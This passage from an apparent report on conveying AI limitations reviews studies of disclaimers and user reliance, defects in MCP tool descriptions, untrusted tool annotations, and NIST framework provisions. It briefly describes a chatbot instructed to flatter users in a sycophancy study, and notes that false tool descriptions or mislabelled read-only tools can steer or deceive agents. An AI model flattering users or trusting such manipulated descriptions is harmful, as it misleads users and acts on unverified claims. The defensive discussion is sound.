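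Other counts vary just as widely. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of questions about children's hip X-rays, found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers, 76.8% of Gemini's and 60.0% of Claude's. Sharma and colleagues found none in the November 2024 version of GPT-4o when they asked about mammograms. A typical disclaimer in the hip study told parents that their child's medical team must review the image. That statement alone would not have counted as a disclaimer under the stricter definition.

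Caveats can also appear or disappear when a model is updated. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* describes refusals and disclaimers that varied more by date and chatbot than by the complaint in the question. A deployer that relies on a model's own caveats may therefore lose them without changing anything. The figures from Sharma, Reis and their colleagues are for models released by mid-2025, so they may not hold for current ones such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

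### General warnings in a classroom and an online test

If users ignore disclaimers, having fewer of them would matter little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of people using AI for tasks and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Its clearest example is a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, in which medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice to about the same extent whether or not they saw the standard notice that it can make mistakes.

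However, the review is based on only a few tests of general warnings, and some other results are more encouraging. In the classroom trial, 199 students on a database course answered a difficult question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. The tutor handled the question badly. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 after using it, while their confidence in their answers rose by nearly a point on a seven-point scale.

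Students whose tutor added caveats lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for the others. If caveats had no effect, a difference this large would appear about 6% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. Students who saw caveats also wrote slightly longer messages, with an average of 26 words instead of 22, perhaps because they were giving the tutor more information. Because the tutor was so often wrong on this question, the trial could not show whether caveats also discouraged students from following good advice.

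That requires an experiment with both good and bad advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 people online and asked each of them to answer two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had arranged for the advice on the logic questions to be right half the time.

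A control group saw the plain advice. A second group saw the advice with the reminder "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw it with coloured highlighting on the words the model was least certain about. The last group saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

The researchers looked only at cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. From these cases they calculated the ratio

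appropriate reliance = (share of good advice followed) / (share of bad advice followed)

A ratio of 1 means that participants could not tell good advice from bad. These were the results for the logic questions:

| What participants saw | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
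| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The simple reminder did best, because it reduced overreliance without a statistically significant loss of useful reliance on either task. Highlighting and leaving out the answer reduced overreliance at least as much, but participants in those groups also seemed to follow less of the good advice. That drop was not statistically significant on the logic questions, but it was on the jar task. There, people who had to finish the calculation themselves moved towards good advice 67% of the time, compared with 91% in the control group, and highlighting made people less willing to adopt a good estimate in full.

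This is only modest support for reminders. The improvement in the ratio was barely significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers made 36 such comparisons, of which one or two would reach significance by chance. Eight did, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them, but it could explain this one. The reminder did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars, and no group ended up with significantly more correct answers than the control group. Across all groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36% to 46% with the advice. It would have reached 62% if people had always chosen the better of their own answer and the model's.

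### A warning before the task

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings that people read once and then had to remember. Participants played doctors and sorted tissue images by whether most cells were dark or light, which supposedly revealed a disease. In the first phase, an AI system labelled each of 60 images. It mislabelled the ten that had one particular 60–40 mix of colours. Participants then sorted 25 more images without the AI, to see whether they would repeat its mistake.

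The three experiments had 175, 198 and 243 participants. In the first, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct. In the second and third, some read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table gives the error rates on the type of image the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
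|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend that developers emphasise the error rate instead of the accuracy. Their data support this only weakly, because the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was well within chance. The "20% wrong" group differed reliably only from people who read nothing about accuracy, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. By then the uninformed group had begun to follow the AI more, while the warned group stayed cautious. The warning did not seem to make people worse at sorting the images that the AI labelled correctly.

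The general warning worked well in the second experiment but largely failed in the third, though the text was the same and the task nearly so. While the AI was on, warned participants made almost as many errors as unwarned ones. After it was off, warned participants no longer did significantly worse than people who had never had its help, while unwarned participants still did. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected people, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups, 15% against 24%, was not significant, so the protection remains unproven.

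People who worked alone got only 4% of the answers wrong, so the images were easy to sort by eye. Yet when the AI suggested a wrong answer, a third of participants' answers were wrong. Participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes, but knowing roughly how often it failed did not help them much in spotting when it was failing. In the first experiment, those who had read nothing about its accuracy estimated its error rate at 22% on average, closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate, and still made the most errors.

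### An accuracy score beside each system

An accuracy figure can also help people decide whether to use a system at all. Erlei and colleagues simulated a market in which 330 participants each made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, and could hand decisions to one of ten AI systems. The good systems were right 90% of the time and the poor ones 15%. Participants earned 30 coins for every correct decision.

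With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw each system's accuracy score, which was high for all the good systems and some poor ones. With full disclosure, they saw the score and the quality of the data behind the system, and could identify a good system with certainty.

Take the earlier case of six poor systems in ten, and suppose that a person working alone is right 55% of the time, as the researchers assumed. The expected accuracy of delegating is then

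no disclosure: 0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 15% = 45%

partial disclosure, choosing a high score: 0.67 × 90% + 0.33 × 15% = 65%

The score makes delegation worthwhile when it otherwise would not be. But if nine in ten systems are poor, even a system with a high score has an expected accuracy of only 34%, so people should ignore the systems and decide for themselves.

Participants with partial disclosure gained where calculations predicted they would. They earned about 36 more coins per ten decisions than those with no disclosure when three in ten systems were poor, and about 24 more when six in ten were, equivalent to roughly 1.2 and 0.8 extra correct answers. They did not delegate more often, but they chose better systems when they delegated. When nine in ten systems were poor, the gain was so small that it could have been due to chance, because people kept delegating when they should have stopped.

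Full disclosure produced a different mistake. Participants almost always avoided the poor systems, but delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Someone who does this and is right 55% of the time alone can expect

0.58 × 90% + 0.42 × 55% = 75%

instead of 90%. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons. The result comes from just 30 people, all in the market where nine systems in ten were poor. The sight of so many bad systems may have put them off the good one.

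Even so, fully informed participants earned far more than uninformed ones, a difference of about three more correct answers in ten. The experiment gives developers a reason to publish measured accuracy, but it also shows that readers can respond to accurate figures by using a good system too little.

A score for the system alone can also mislead when the result depends on the person using it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public used AI models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. The models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when researchers tested them alone. People using the models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their ordinary resources. A "95% accurate" label based on the models' own score would have greatly overstated how well users could expect to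 do.

### Lower trust, same decisions

A warning can change what people think of a system without changing what they do with its advice. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, an exaggerated form of sycophancy, which is the tendency of models to flatter and agree with their users.

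One group saw no label, while the others saw a permanent banner above the chat. The mildest banner stated only that the chatbot was an AI and not human. A more specific one added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The two specific banners made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to return, but these effects were small (0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations). People who saw the specific banners were about as convinced that they had been in the right as those who saw none, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. A small benefit is still possible, because the margins of error include a reduction of up to 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right.

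Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations. Flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and the banners did not change that feeling. People also tend to believe that others are more easily influenced than they are themselves, so a reader can accept that the chatbot flatters its users and still think it is correct this time.

In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, which Blanchard's team reviewed, a warning about AI as a source of information made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. *But it sounded confident* reports that disclaimers on medical answers had only a modest and inconsistent link with people's willingness to seek a second opinion. The disclaimer made no difference in one scenario, about a rash.

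Developers who survey users on whether they noticed a warning, or whether they trust the system less, can wrongly conclude that the warning works. Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring separately whether people doubt an answer, try to check it, succeed in checking it and rely on it in the end. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but far fewer measured doubt or checking.

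### Why the results differ

More specific wording helps when it shows readers where to look. Cabrera and colleagues found that people got better at detecting errors in three kinds of task when given descriptions of the situations in which an AI system tended to fail. In the *Explanation Navigator* experiment, stating an explanation's scope helped people recognise more of the questions it could not answer. The sycophancy banner was also specific, but it described a tendency that could affect any sentence in the conversation, so readers had no particular place to look.

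They also had no easy way to check. Someone with a logic question can reread the argument, and a clerk can compare a handwritten field with the scan. But a person in a family quarrel has nothing to check the advice against, and a patient usually cannot judge a diagnosis. In those cases a warning has to direct the reader to someone who can judge the answer, so advice to see a doctor may help more than a statement about the model's qualifications.

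Developers can make answers easier to check by linking to sources. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which such links reduced reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Readers can compare an answer with its source, but an explanation can simply make the answer feel complete. Still, the tissue experiments, in which participants needed only to look at the image in front of them, show that people may skip even an easy check.

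When users work out their own answer may matter as much as when they see the warning. In both the classroom trial and the 400-person experiment, participants had to answer the question themselves before they saw the model's advice. This gave them something to compare the advice with, and Bo, Wan and Anderson acknowledge that it may have made people more careful even without a warning. Most chatbot users ask first and think about the answer afterwards, so a reminder that worked on people who had already formed an answer could be less effective for them.

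The effect of the stakes is harder to judge. Participants in the 400-person experiment could earn a bonus of at most 26 US cents, and no real patient depended on the tissue samples. People may check more carefully when their health or job is at risk, but the review found no study that used the same design to compare higher-risk and lower-risk topics. The stakes also affect whether a warning is worthwhile. A warning that makes people reject some correct advice may be worth having in medicine if it prevents a few dangerous mistakes, but it would be a nuisance in a tool that suggests film titles.

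People's trust also depends on who offers the system. Several students in the classroom trial said they trusted the tutor because their instructor had approved it, and one wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be the tutor's responsibility. Blanchard and colleagues argue that a company sends conflicting messages when it advertises its assistant as reliable and then adds a line, usually smaller than the advertisement, saying that the assistant can make mistakes.

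Repetition could weaken a warning that works at first. People learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Bo, Wan and Anderson raise this concern about their own reminder, which participants saw on only four questions in a session of about ten minutes. Someone who uses a chatbot at work may see the same reminder thousands of times a year. The researchers suggest varying the reminder or showing it only when errors are especially likely.

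Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, ten of which are wrong. If a permanent warning appears beside every answer, a reader who heeds it must make 100 checks to find the ten errors. If the software instead flags only 20 answers, including eight of the wrong ones, the reader makes 20 checks and finds a mistake in two out of five, which is a reason to keep checking. However, two errors remain among the 80 unflagged answers, where the absence of a warning may make the reader less careful.

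Warnings in a model's answers are useful only if they appear more often when the answers are wrong. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested both models on ten invented cases. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no correlation between how often the answers to a case carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful. A patient with an eye emergency would therefore have learned almost nothing about an answer's safety from whether it carried a disclaimer.

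## Tool descriptions written for AI agents

AI agents can call tools, which are pieces of software that do things such as search the web, send an email or look up share prices. An agent usually receives a tool's description before it can call the tool, so a limitation written there at least reaches the agent, whereas a person can use a chatbot without reading the warning beneath it. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard proposed by Anthropic and adopted by OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. According to the protocol's July release announcement, its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

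### How an agent calls a tool

An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. The agent connects to it through a client, which passes messages between the server and the agent's language model. The current rules are in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a part of the specification dated 28 July 2026. With a tool for share prices, a call goes like this:

1. The client sends the server a request called `tools/list`.
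2. The server replies with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for each tool. The schema is a machine-readable definition of the inputs that the tool accepts, such as a company's ticker symbol.
3. The client gives this material to the model along with the user's question.
4. The model chooses a tool and fills in the arguments, which are the values for each input, such as AAPL for Apple and a start date.
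5. The client sends the arguments to the server in a `tools/call` request. The server runs the tool's code and returns a result or an error.
6. The model answers the user or calls another tool.

The main reader of a tool description is the model, although the specification defines the description as "human-readable". The description serves the model as both documentation and instruction. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a page for programmers, explains that Anthropic's software inserts tool definitions into the system prompt, the text that instructs a model before a conversation starts. A sentence such as "use this tool for all financial questions" therefore appears alongside the deployer's own instructions, and the model may follow it.

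The model does not receive the code behind the tool. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, describe a tool as a name, a description, a schema and an implementation, of which the model gets only the first three. They express its choice as

chosen tool = the tool t with the highest P(t | request, name, description, schema)

where P is the probability that the model picks t. The implementation does not appear in the formula. Two tools with identical code can therefore have very different chances, and a false description works as well as a true one until the call returns. A human programmer with doubts could read the code or try the tool out first.

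Some agents do not load every tool description at the start. Anthropic offers a search function for agents whose tool definitions take up more than about 10,000 tokens. With search, an agent reads about a tool's limits only if the search finds that tool.

### A stock-price tool with a 60-day limit

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses a tool that fetches past share prices from Yahoo Finance. According to the tool's description, intraday data (prices within a trading day) cannot go back more than 60 days. If a user asks in December for Apple's minute-by-minute prices on 10 March, an agent that has read the description can explain that the tool doesn't have them and offer the daily price instead.

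Without the line, the agent will probably make the call, because one minute is a valid interval and 10 March is a valid date. If the server returns an error that explains the limit, the agent can change its request. If the server returns an empty result, the agent may try several variations, conclude that the shares did not trade that day, or give the daily price without mentioning the substitution. The user could easily miss either of the last two mistakes.

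When Hasan and colleagues requested Salesforce's share price with 2 December 2020 as both the start and end date, this tool returned nothing, although that Wednesday was a normal trading day. The tool requires the two dates to differ.

The paper's example of a failure involves a different gap in the same description. The developer told readers to use either a "period" or a start and end, but did not name the date inputs or give their format. An agent answering a question about last March uses the period instead and downloads several years of prices, which is slow and expensive. Another version of the server names the inputs and specifies their format, so the agent fetches only the days it needs.

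Even the 60-day line is only roughly right. According to MarketParquet, a data vendor with an interest in pointing out the gaps, Yahoo supplies one-minute prices for about the last 30 days and hourly prices for about two years. An agent that followed the line would wrongly turn down a request for hourly prices from March. It would also try to get minute-by-minute prices from 45 days ago, and fail. A more useful description might read:

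> Returns past share prices for one company. One-minute prices go back about 30 days and hourly prices about two years. For older dates, use daily prices and tell the user you did so. The end date must be later than the start date. If they are the same, the result is empty even when the market was open.

The last sentence may be the most valuable, because an empty result does not look like an error. The developer could also have the server check the dates and return an error that gives the limit.

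### How many descriptions leave out limits

Hasan and colleagues examined 856 tools on 103 MCP servers that earlier research had used. Official organisations such as GitHub and PayPal maintained 23 of the servers, and the open-source community maintained the rest. To decide what a good description contains, the researchers read Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources, and settled on six parts:

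- **Purpose:** what the tool does.
- **Guidelines:** when and how to use it.
- **Limitations:** what it does not do or return, and where it may fail.
- **Parameter explanation:** what each input means and how it changes the result.
- **Length and completeness:** at least three or four sentences, and more for a complex tool.
- **Examples:** sample uses that add to the explanation without replacing it.

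Nine of the 15 sources recommended describing a tool's purpose. Only two recommended describing its limitations, and both are listed under Anthropic in the paper's references.

Three language models then scored each part of every description from 1 to 5. To earn a 5 for limitations, a description must clearly state what the tool does not return, the boundaries of its scope and its important constraints. A vague or incomplete statement earns a 3, and a description with no caveats earns a 1. If the three scores average below 3, the description is counted as having a defect called an "unstated limitation".

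By this measure, 89.8% of the tools (about 769) had unstated limitations, the most common of the six defects. Missing guidelines came second at 89.3%, and the least common defect, an unclear purpose, affected 56%. Official servers did no better than community ones. PayPal described its tool for creating invoices only as "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

Even a vague statement of limitations could pass, which makes the failure rate more striking. However, the models scored the text without seeing the code, so the scores don't show whether a tool had limits worth mentioning or whether the stated limits were true. A tool that returns the current time may need no caveats, but its description would still fail without them. The three models' scores for limitations mostly agreed (0.84 out of 1), but the researchers did not compare them with human reviewers' scores.

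Wang and colleagues did look at the code. They gathered 10,831 servers from five public sources in March 2025 and used GPT-4o mini to compare descriptions with the programs behind them. The resulting list has 18 types of defect, including these:

| Defect | Number found |
|---|---|
| Tool name that other tools also use | 7,894 |
| Wrong explanation of an input | 3,449 |
| No description of what the tool returns | 3,093 |
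| Unclear boundaries | 1,137 |
| Behaviour in the code that the description omits | 931 |
| Side effects left out | 773 |
| Behaviour in the description that the code lacks | 572 |

Wang and colleagues found about one case of unclear boundaries for every nine servers, far below the 89.8% that Hasan and colleagues reported. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. Hasan and colleagues counted a failure to state limits as a defect in itself, whereas Wang and colleagues treated unclear boundaries as a kind of inaccuracy. Wang and colleagues also calculated prevalence per server, although one server can offer many tools.

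The wrong explanations may do more harm than the missing ones. An agent may test an unexplained input or ask the user about it, but it has no reason to do either if the input comes with a confident but false explanation.

### What happens when descriptions get fuller

Hasan and colleagues tested whether better descriptions help, using MCP-Universe, a set of 231 tasks in six fields, including finance, map searches and web searches. They had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the tools' descriptions. That model had no information about the tools' limits either, so the researchers ran each tool on at least one request that should work and one that should fail, and gave the model the records of those runs. Four models then attempted the tasks, and a task counted as a success only if the answer passed every automatic check.

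| Model | Success before | Success after | Steps before | Steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain in success rate was 5.85 percentage points, but the average number of steps per task, such as calls to the model, rose by a median of 67.46%. More steps take more time and money, although some of the extra work was useful. On one map task, Qwen3-Next took 19 steps instead of 9 and passed 10 of the 11 checks instead of 8, but it still failed the task.

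Performance got worse in 4 of 24 cases (16.67%), where a case is one model in one field. Judging by the percentages, three of these declines were of a single task each. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 completed five fewer of the 55 web-search tasks, but the "before" result came from tests with a different search service. Fuller descriptions therefore seem to have done less damage than the 16.67% figure suggests.

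The gains for three of the models are also less certain than they look, because the "before" results come from the original publication of the benchmark and conditions may have changed since. The researchers ran only Qwen3-Next with both the old and the new descriptions. It completed 36 tasks with the old descriptions and 49 with the new ones, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02). Because this model can handle less text at once, its new descriptions contained only the purpose, guidelines and limitations. On average, it took fewer steps with them than with the old ones.

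This is the best evidence in the study that a short description with limitations can help without raising the average number of steps. But the paper also reports that about 74% of Qwen3-Next's tasks took more steps. For the average to fall, the remaining tasks would have had to shorten by more than 12 steps on average, so one of the two figures may be wrong.

### Whether the limitations part helps

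Hasan and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing parts of the descriptions to see which ones matter. They chose five combinations of model and field and tested descriptions containing only the purpose and one other part. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| What the agent read | Finance (GPT-4.1) | Maps (GPT-4.1) | Code repositories (Qwen3-Coder) | 3D design (Qwen3-Coder) | Web search (GLM-4.5) |
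|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description | 40.0% | 8.9% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 27.3% |
| All parts | 57.5% | 31.0% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Purpose and guidelines | 67.5% | 20.0% | 18.2% | 15.8% | 12.7% |
| Purpose and limitations | 47.5% | 24.5% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 16.4% |
| Purpose and examples | 62.5% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 26.3% | 10.9% |
| Purpose and parameters | 40.0% | 20.0% | 6.1% | 15.8% | 18.2% |

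These results cannot isolate the value of stating limitations, because no run left out only the limitations or included only the purpose. In maps, 3D design and web search, agents that read about limitations completed just one or two more tasks per domain than agents that read guidelines. In finance, they completed eight fewer.

Bad wording is a likely reason for the finance result. In the limitations for the stock-price tool, GPT-4.1 mini had written that "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability", which an agent cannot act on. The guidelines for the same tool advised setting the end date one day later than expected, because the tool returns the previous day's closing price. This advice describes a limitation and its remedy, though it appeared under another heading. The finance test therefore partly compared vague text with useful text.

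Anthropic's *Define tools* recommends "extremely detailed descriptions" and calls them by far the most important factor in how well tools work. It advises developers to write at least three or four sentences per tool, explain when not to use it, and include important caveats or limitations, such as information the tool does not return. The ablation supports the advice about content better than the advice about length, since two well-chosen parts of the description worked better than the full description in finance. Developers may have to test their own tools to find out which details are worth including.

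Some tools create something that later calls rely on, such as a shopping basket. The Model Context Protocol specification advises developers to put the expiry rule in the description of the tool that creates it, for instance "baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity". The agent then learns about the limit before it creates a basket.

### Why a modest description may lose

When several tools can do the same job, an AI agent has to choose between them based on their descriptions. Wang and colleagues tested how much the wording matters by giving GPT-4o mini tools with identical code but different descriptions. They replaced the tools' names with random identifiers and started a new session for each of 1,000 requests. For each quality a description could have, they compared how often the model chose a tool whose description did well on that quality with how often it chose one whose description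 did badly.

| Quality of the description | Chosen when good | Chosen when poor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear about what the tool does and when to use it | 17.8% | 6.2% | +11.6 points |
| Accurate | 15.9% | 7.1% | +8.8 points |
| Complete | 14.3% | 8.4% | +5.9 points |
| Concise | 10.6% | 9.1% | +1.5 points |

The experiment gives no separate figure for limits because it counts a tool's boundaries under accuracy and its side effects under completeness. Completeness made more difference when the user's request was detailed (8.3 points) than when it was very short (3.6 points). The finer points of a tool matter little for a request such as "Read file".

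The researchers then took ten groups of five real servers that did the same job and rewrote the description of one server in each group. The model chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, and the rate ranged from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems. Random choice would have picked it 20% of the time. The researchers did not report how often the model had chosen the same servers before the rewrite, so the gain could be larger or smaller than 52 points. The advantage would shrink if competitors improved their descriptions too.

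The rewritten descriptions were supposed to be accurate and to cover side effects, so this candour evidently did not keep the model from choosing the tools. But the model could not check the descriptions, and it would probably have chosen a tool just as often if the developer had written an equally clear but false one. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research on attacks that edit descriptions to manipulate an agent's choice.

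Two stock-price tools might use the same Yahoo data but have different descriptions. One developer accurately writes that minute-by-minute prices go back about 30 days. The other promises "complete price history at any interval". If a user wants minute-by-minute prices from March, the agent should not call the first tool, because it cannot provide them. But the agent then calls the second tool, which fails. The agent may also choose the second tool for last week's prices, which the first could have provided, because the second appears to do more.

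Neither study compared an honest caveat with a false boast, so they don't show how many calls a tool loses by disclosing a limitation. The incentive is still bad because, as in the market Erlei and colleagues described, sellers have a reason to reveal their weaknesses only if buyers can verify quality. An agent can sometimes verify a tool's quality after calling it, but it loses that knowledge if the next session starts from nothing, as every session did in the selection experiments. A client that kept a record of failed calls would give honest developers a better chance of having their tools chosen.

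Hasan and colleagues suggest that the registries where developers publish MCP servers scan tool descriptions and award quality badges. A scan of the text alone could award a badge to a well-written but false description. Comparing the text with the code would catch more false descriptions, but only where the developer publishes the code. Running the tool on requests that should fail, as Hasan and colleagues did when rewriting descriptions, works even when the code is unpublished.

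They also propose splitting the description into separate fields, so that an agent with limited context space could first read what each tool is for, then load further details only for the one it calls. This would save tokens, but if the limitations were among those further details, the agent would read them only after choosing a tool.

### Annotations and whether clients can trust them

MCP developers can also attach annotations, which are optional labels for a tool's behaviour. Four of them are yes-or-no hints that the client can act on without interpreting prose. If a developer leaves one out, the client should assume the riskier answer.

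| Hint | What it indicates | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite something | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | No |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems | Yes |

A client might let an agent call a read-only tool freely but ask the user to confirm before a destructive one runs. The hints cover what a tool might do to the world but not how reliable its results are. A developer could correctly label the stock-price tool as read-only and open-world, but the agent would still have no information about the 60-day limit, which has to go in the description.

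The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In a March post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), the maintainers explain that a server can label itself read-only and still delete the user's files. While the format was under discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, had asked what use a client could make of a label it could not trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

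The Model Context Protocol security principles extend the same caution to descriptions of tool behaviour in general, but acknowledge that the protocol cannot enforce it. Descriptions are harder to distrust than hints, because a client can ignore `readOnlyHint` and ask for confirmation every time, but it can't withhold a description from the model without making the tool nearly unusable. The model therefore reads text from untrusted servers along with the rest of its input.

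A trusted server is usually one that the user's own company runs, or one from a supplier it knows. In practice, according to the maintainers, most clients treat any installed server as trusted. Many servers have no annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. As of March 2026, no client showed annotations when asking a user to approve a call, so the user might have to decide from only the tool's name and arguments.

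## What NIST and other voluntary frameworks ask for

In January 2023, NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of recommended practices for organisations that build, buy or use AI systems. Its most important provisions on limitations are that an organisation should record where its system stops being reliable, and that the system should fail safely when someone uses it beyond that point. Congress called for the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, but following it is voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023).

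A provision therefore binds an organisation only where something else adopts it, such as a contract, a law or the organisation's own policy. If a city bought the form reader under a contract that included one of NIST's provisions, the company would have to meet it. Voluntary guidance can also gain force without formal adoption. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a law firm's note on a different NIST document, suggests that the framework could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. The same could happen with NIST's guidance on limitations if a customer's lawyer asks why a supplier never kept a record that NIST had recommended for years.

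### How the framework is organised

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies and decides who is responsible for what. Under Map, it works out what the system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests and monitors the system, and under Manage, it responds to the risks it has found.

Each function contains categories, which contain subcategories such as MAP 2.2. Each subcategory describes a result in a sentence or two. Govern and Map together have 37 subcategories, but NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists them, warns readers not to treat the framework as a checklist. Organisations may pick the parts that suit them. NIST expects most to start with Govern and Map, after which they should know enough to decide whether to build or deploy the system.

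Many subcategories end with "are documented" or "is documented". This wording does not specify who writes the document, what it looks like or who receives it.

### Seven provisions on limitations

The table paraphrases the provisions that bear most directly on limitations and applies each to the form reader.

| Provision | What the organisation should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 1.1 | Understand and record the intended purposes, the users' expectations, and the assumptions and limitations that go with them | Clerks expect the software to read any form the office receives |
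| MAP 2.2 | Record the system's knowledge limits and how people may use and oversee its output | A clerk has to check handwriting |
| MAP 3.3 | Specify the scope of application, given what the system can do | Application forms, but not medical prescriptions |
| MEASURE 1.1 | Record the risks that it will not or cannot measure | Nobody has measured how often clerks overlook a misreading |
| MEASURE 2.5 | Show that the system is valid and reliable, and record how far this holds outside the conditions of development | The company tested office scans, but not phone photographs |
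| MEASURE 2.6 | Show that the system is safe and can fail safely, particularly beyond its knowledge limits | The software holds a handwritten field instead of saving it |
| GOVERN 4.2 | Record risks and potential impacts, and communicate about the impacts more broadly | A wrong account number can send a payment to a stranger |

MEASURE 1.1 is the most unusual because it gives developers a reason to write down what they do not know. It applies equally to a company that could not run a test and one that skipped it to save money. For a general-purpose chatbot, a full list of untested uses would be endless, so the developer would have to choose those customers are likely to try.

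GOVERN 4.2 comes closest to recommending public disclosure, but it covers only the communication of impacts, and NIST does not name an audience. A company could publish a general statement about how document software affects employment, withhold the handwriting result and still claim to have followed the provision.

MAP 2.2 concerns what is documented about a system, while MEASURE 2.6 concerns how the system behaves. The form company can satisfy the first by writing that the software often misreads handwriting and that a clerk should check the results. But if the software saves every misreading straight to the database, it does not fail safely, even though the documentation is accurate. Software that holds every handwritten field protects the database even if the company has documented nothing, but a customer who does not know why the fields are waiting may well switch the feature off.

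The second provision also depends on the first, because a company must decide where its system's knowledge limits are before it can test whether the system fails safely beyond them.

### The Playbook's advice on knowledge limits

NIST publishes a companion guide, the Playbook, with suggestions for carrying out each subcategory. NIST's *Map*, the part that covers the Map function, explains that people who work on one part of an AI system often cannot see the others, and that users may trust the output too much or too little. It recommends defining knowledge limits during design, then confirming and refining them through testing. For MAP 2.2 it suggests six actions:

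1. Record the settings, environments and conditions that are outside the intended use.
2. Design the system around end users' work and tools, with their feedback.
3. Test people and the system together under nearly real conditions, and record the results.
4. Use feedback to find out whether the system achieved its purpose and whether end users understand its output correctly.
5. Record which data and other AI systems this one depends on, and which depend on it.
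6. Record connections to outside networks, financial markets and critical infrastructure that could spread harm.

Only the first action is a limitation statement in the usual sense. The third and fourth are more demanding, but the experiments on warnings suggest that they are worth doing. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, a developer that tested only the models, without members of the public, would have recorded the wrong limit. Developers would also learn from the fourth action whether a warning changes what users do or only what they think of the system.

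The fifth action matters to companies that build on someone else's model. If the form company's supplier updates its text-recognition model, the recorded accuracy on handwriting may no longer hold, and the company needs to know to test it again.

The Playbook also contains questions that organisations can answer in their documentation. One question, under MAP 1.1, is whether the person responsible for the AI's decisions knows its intended uses and limitations. Another, under MAP 2.2, is what information end users and other outsiders can get about the system's limitations. These are good questions, but an organisation can answer the second by stating that it makes no such information available.

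### A sample record for the form reader

NIST does not supply a form for this, so the layout below is one possibility. It continues the invented example, in which the company has now programmed the software to hold handwritten fields for a clerk and has run the same 4,400 test fields through it again.

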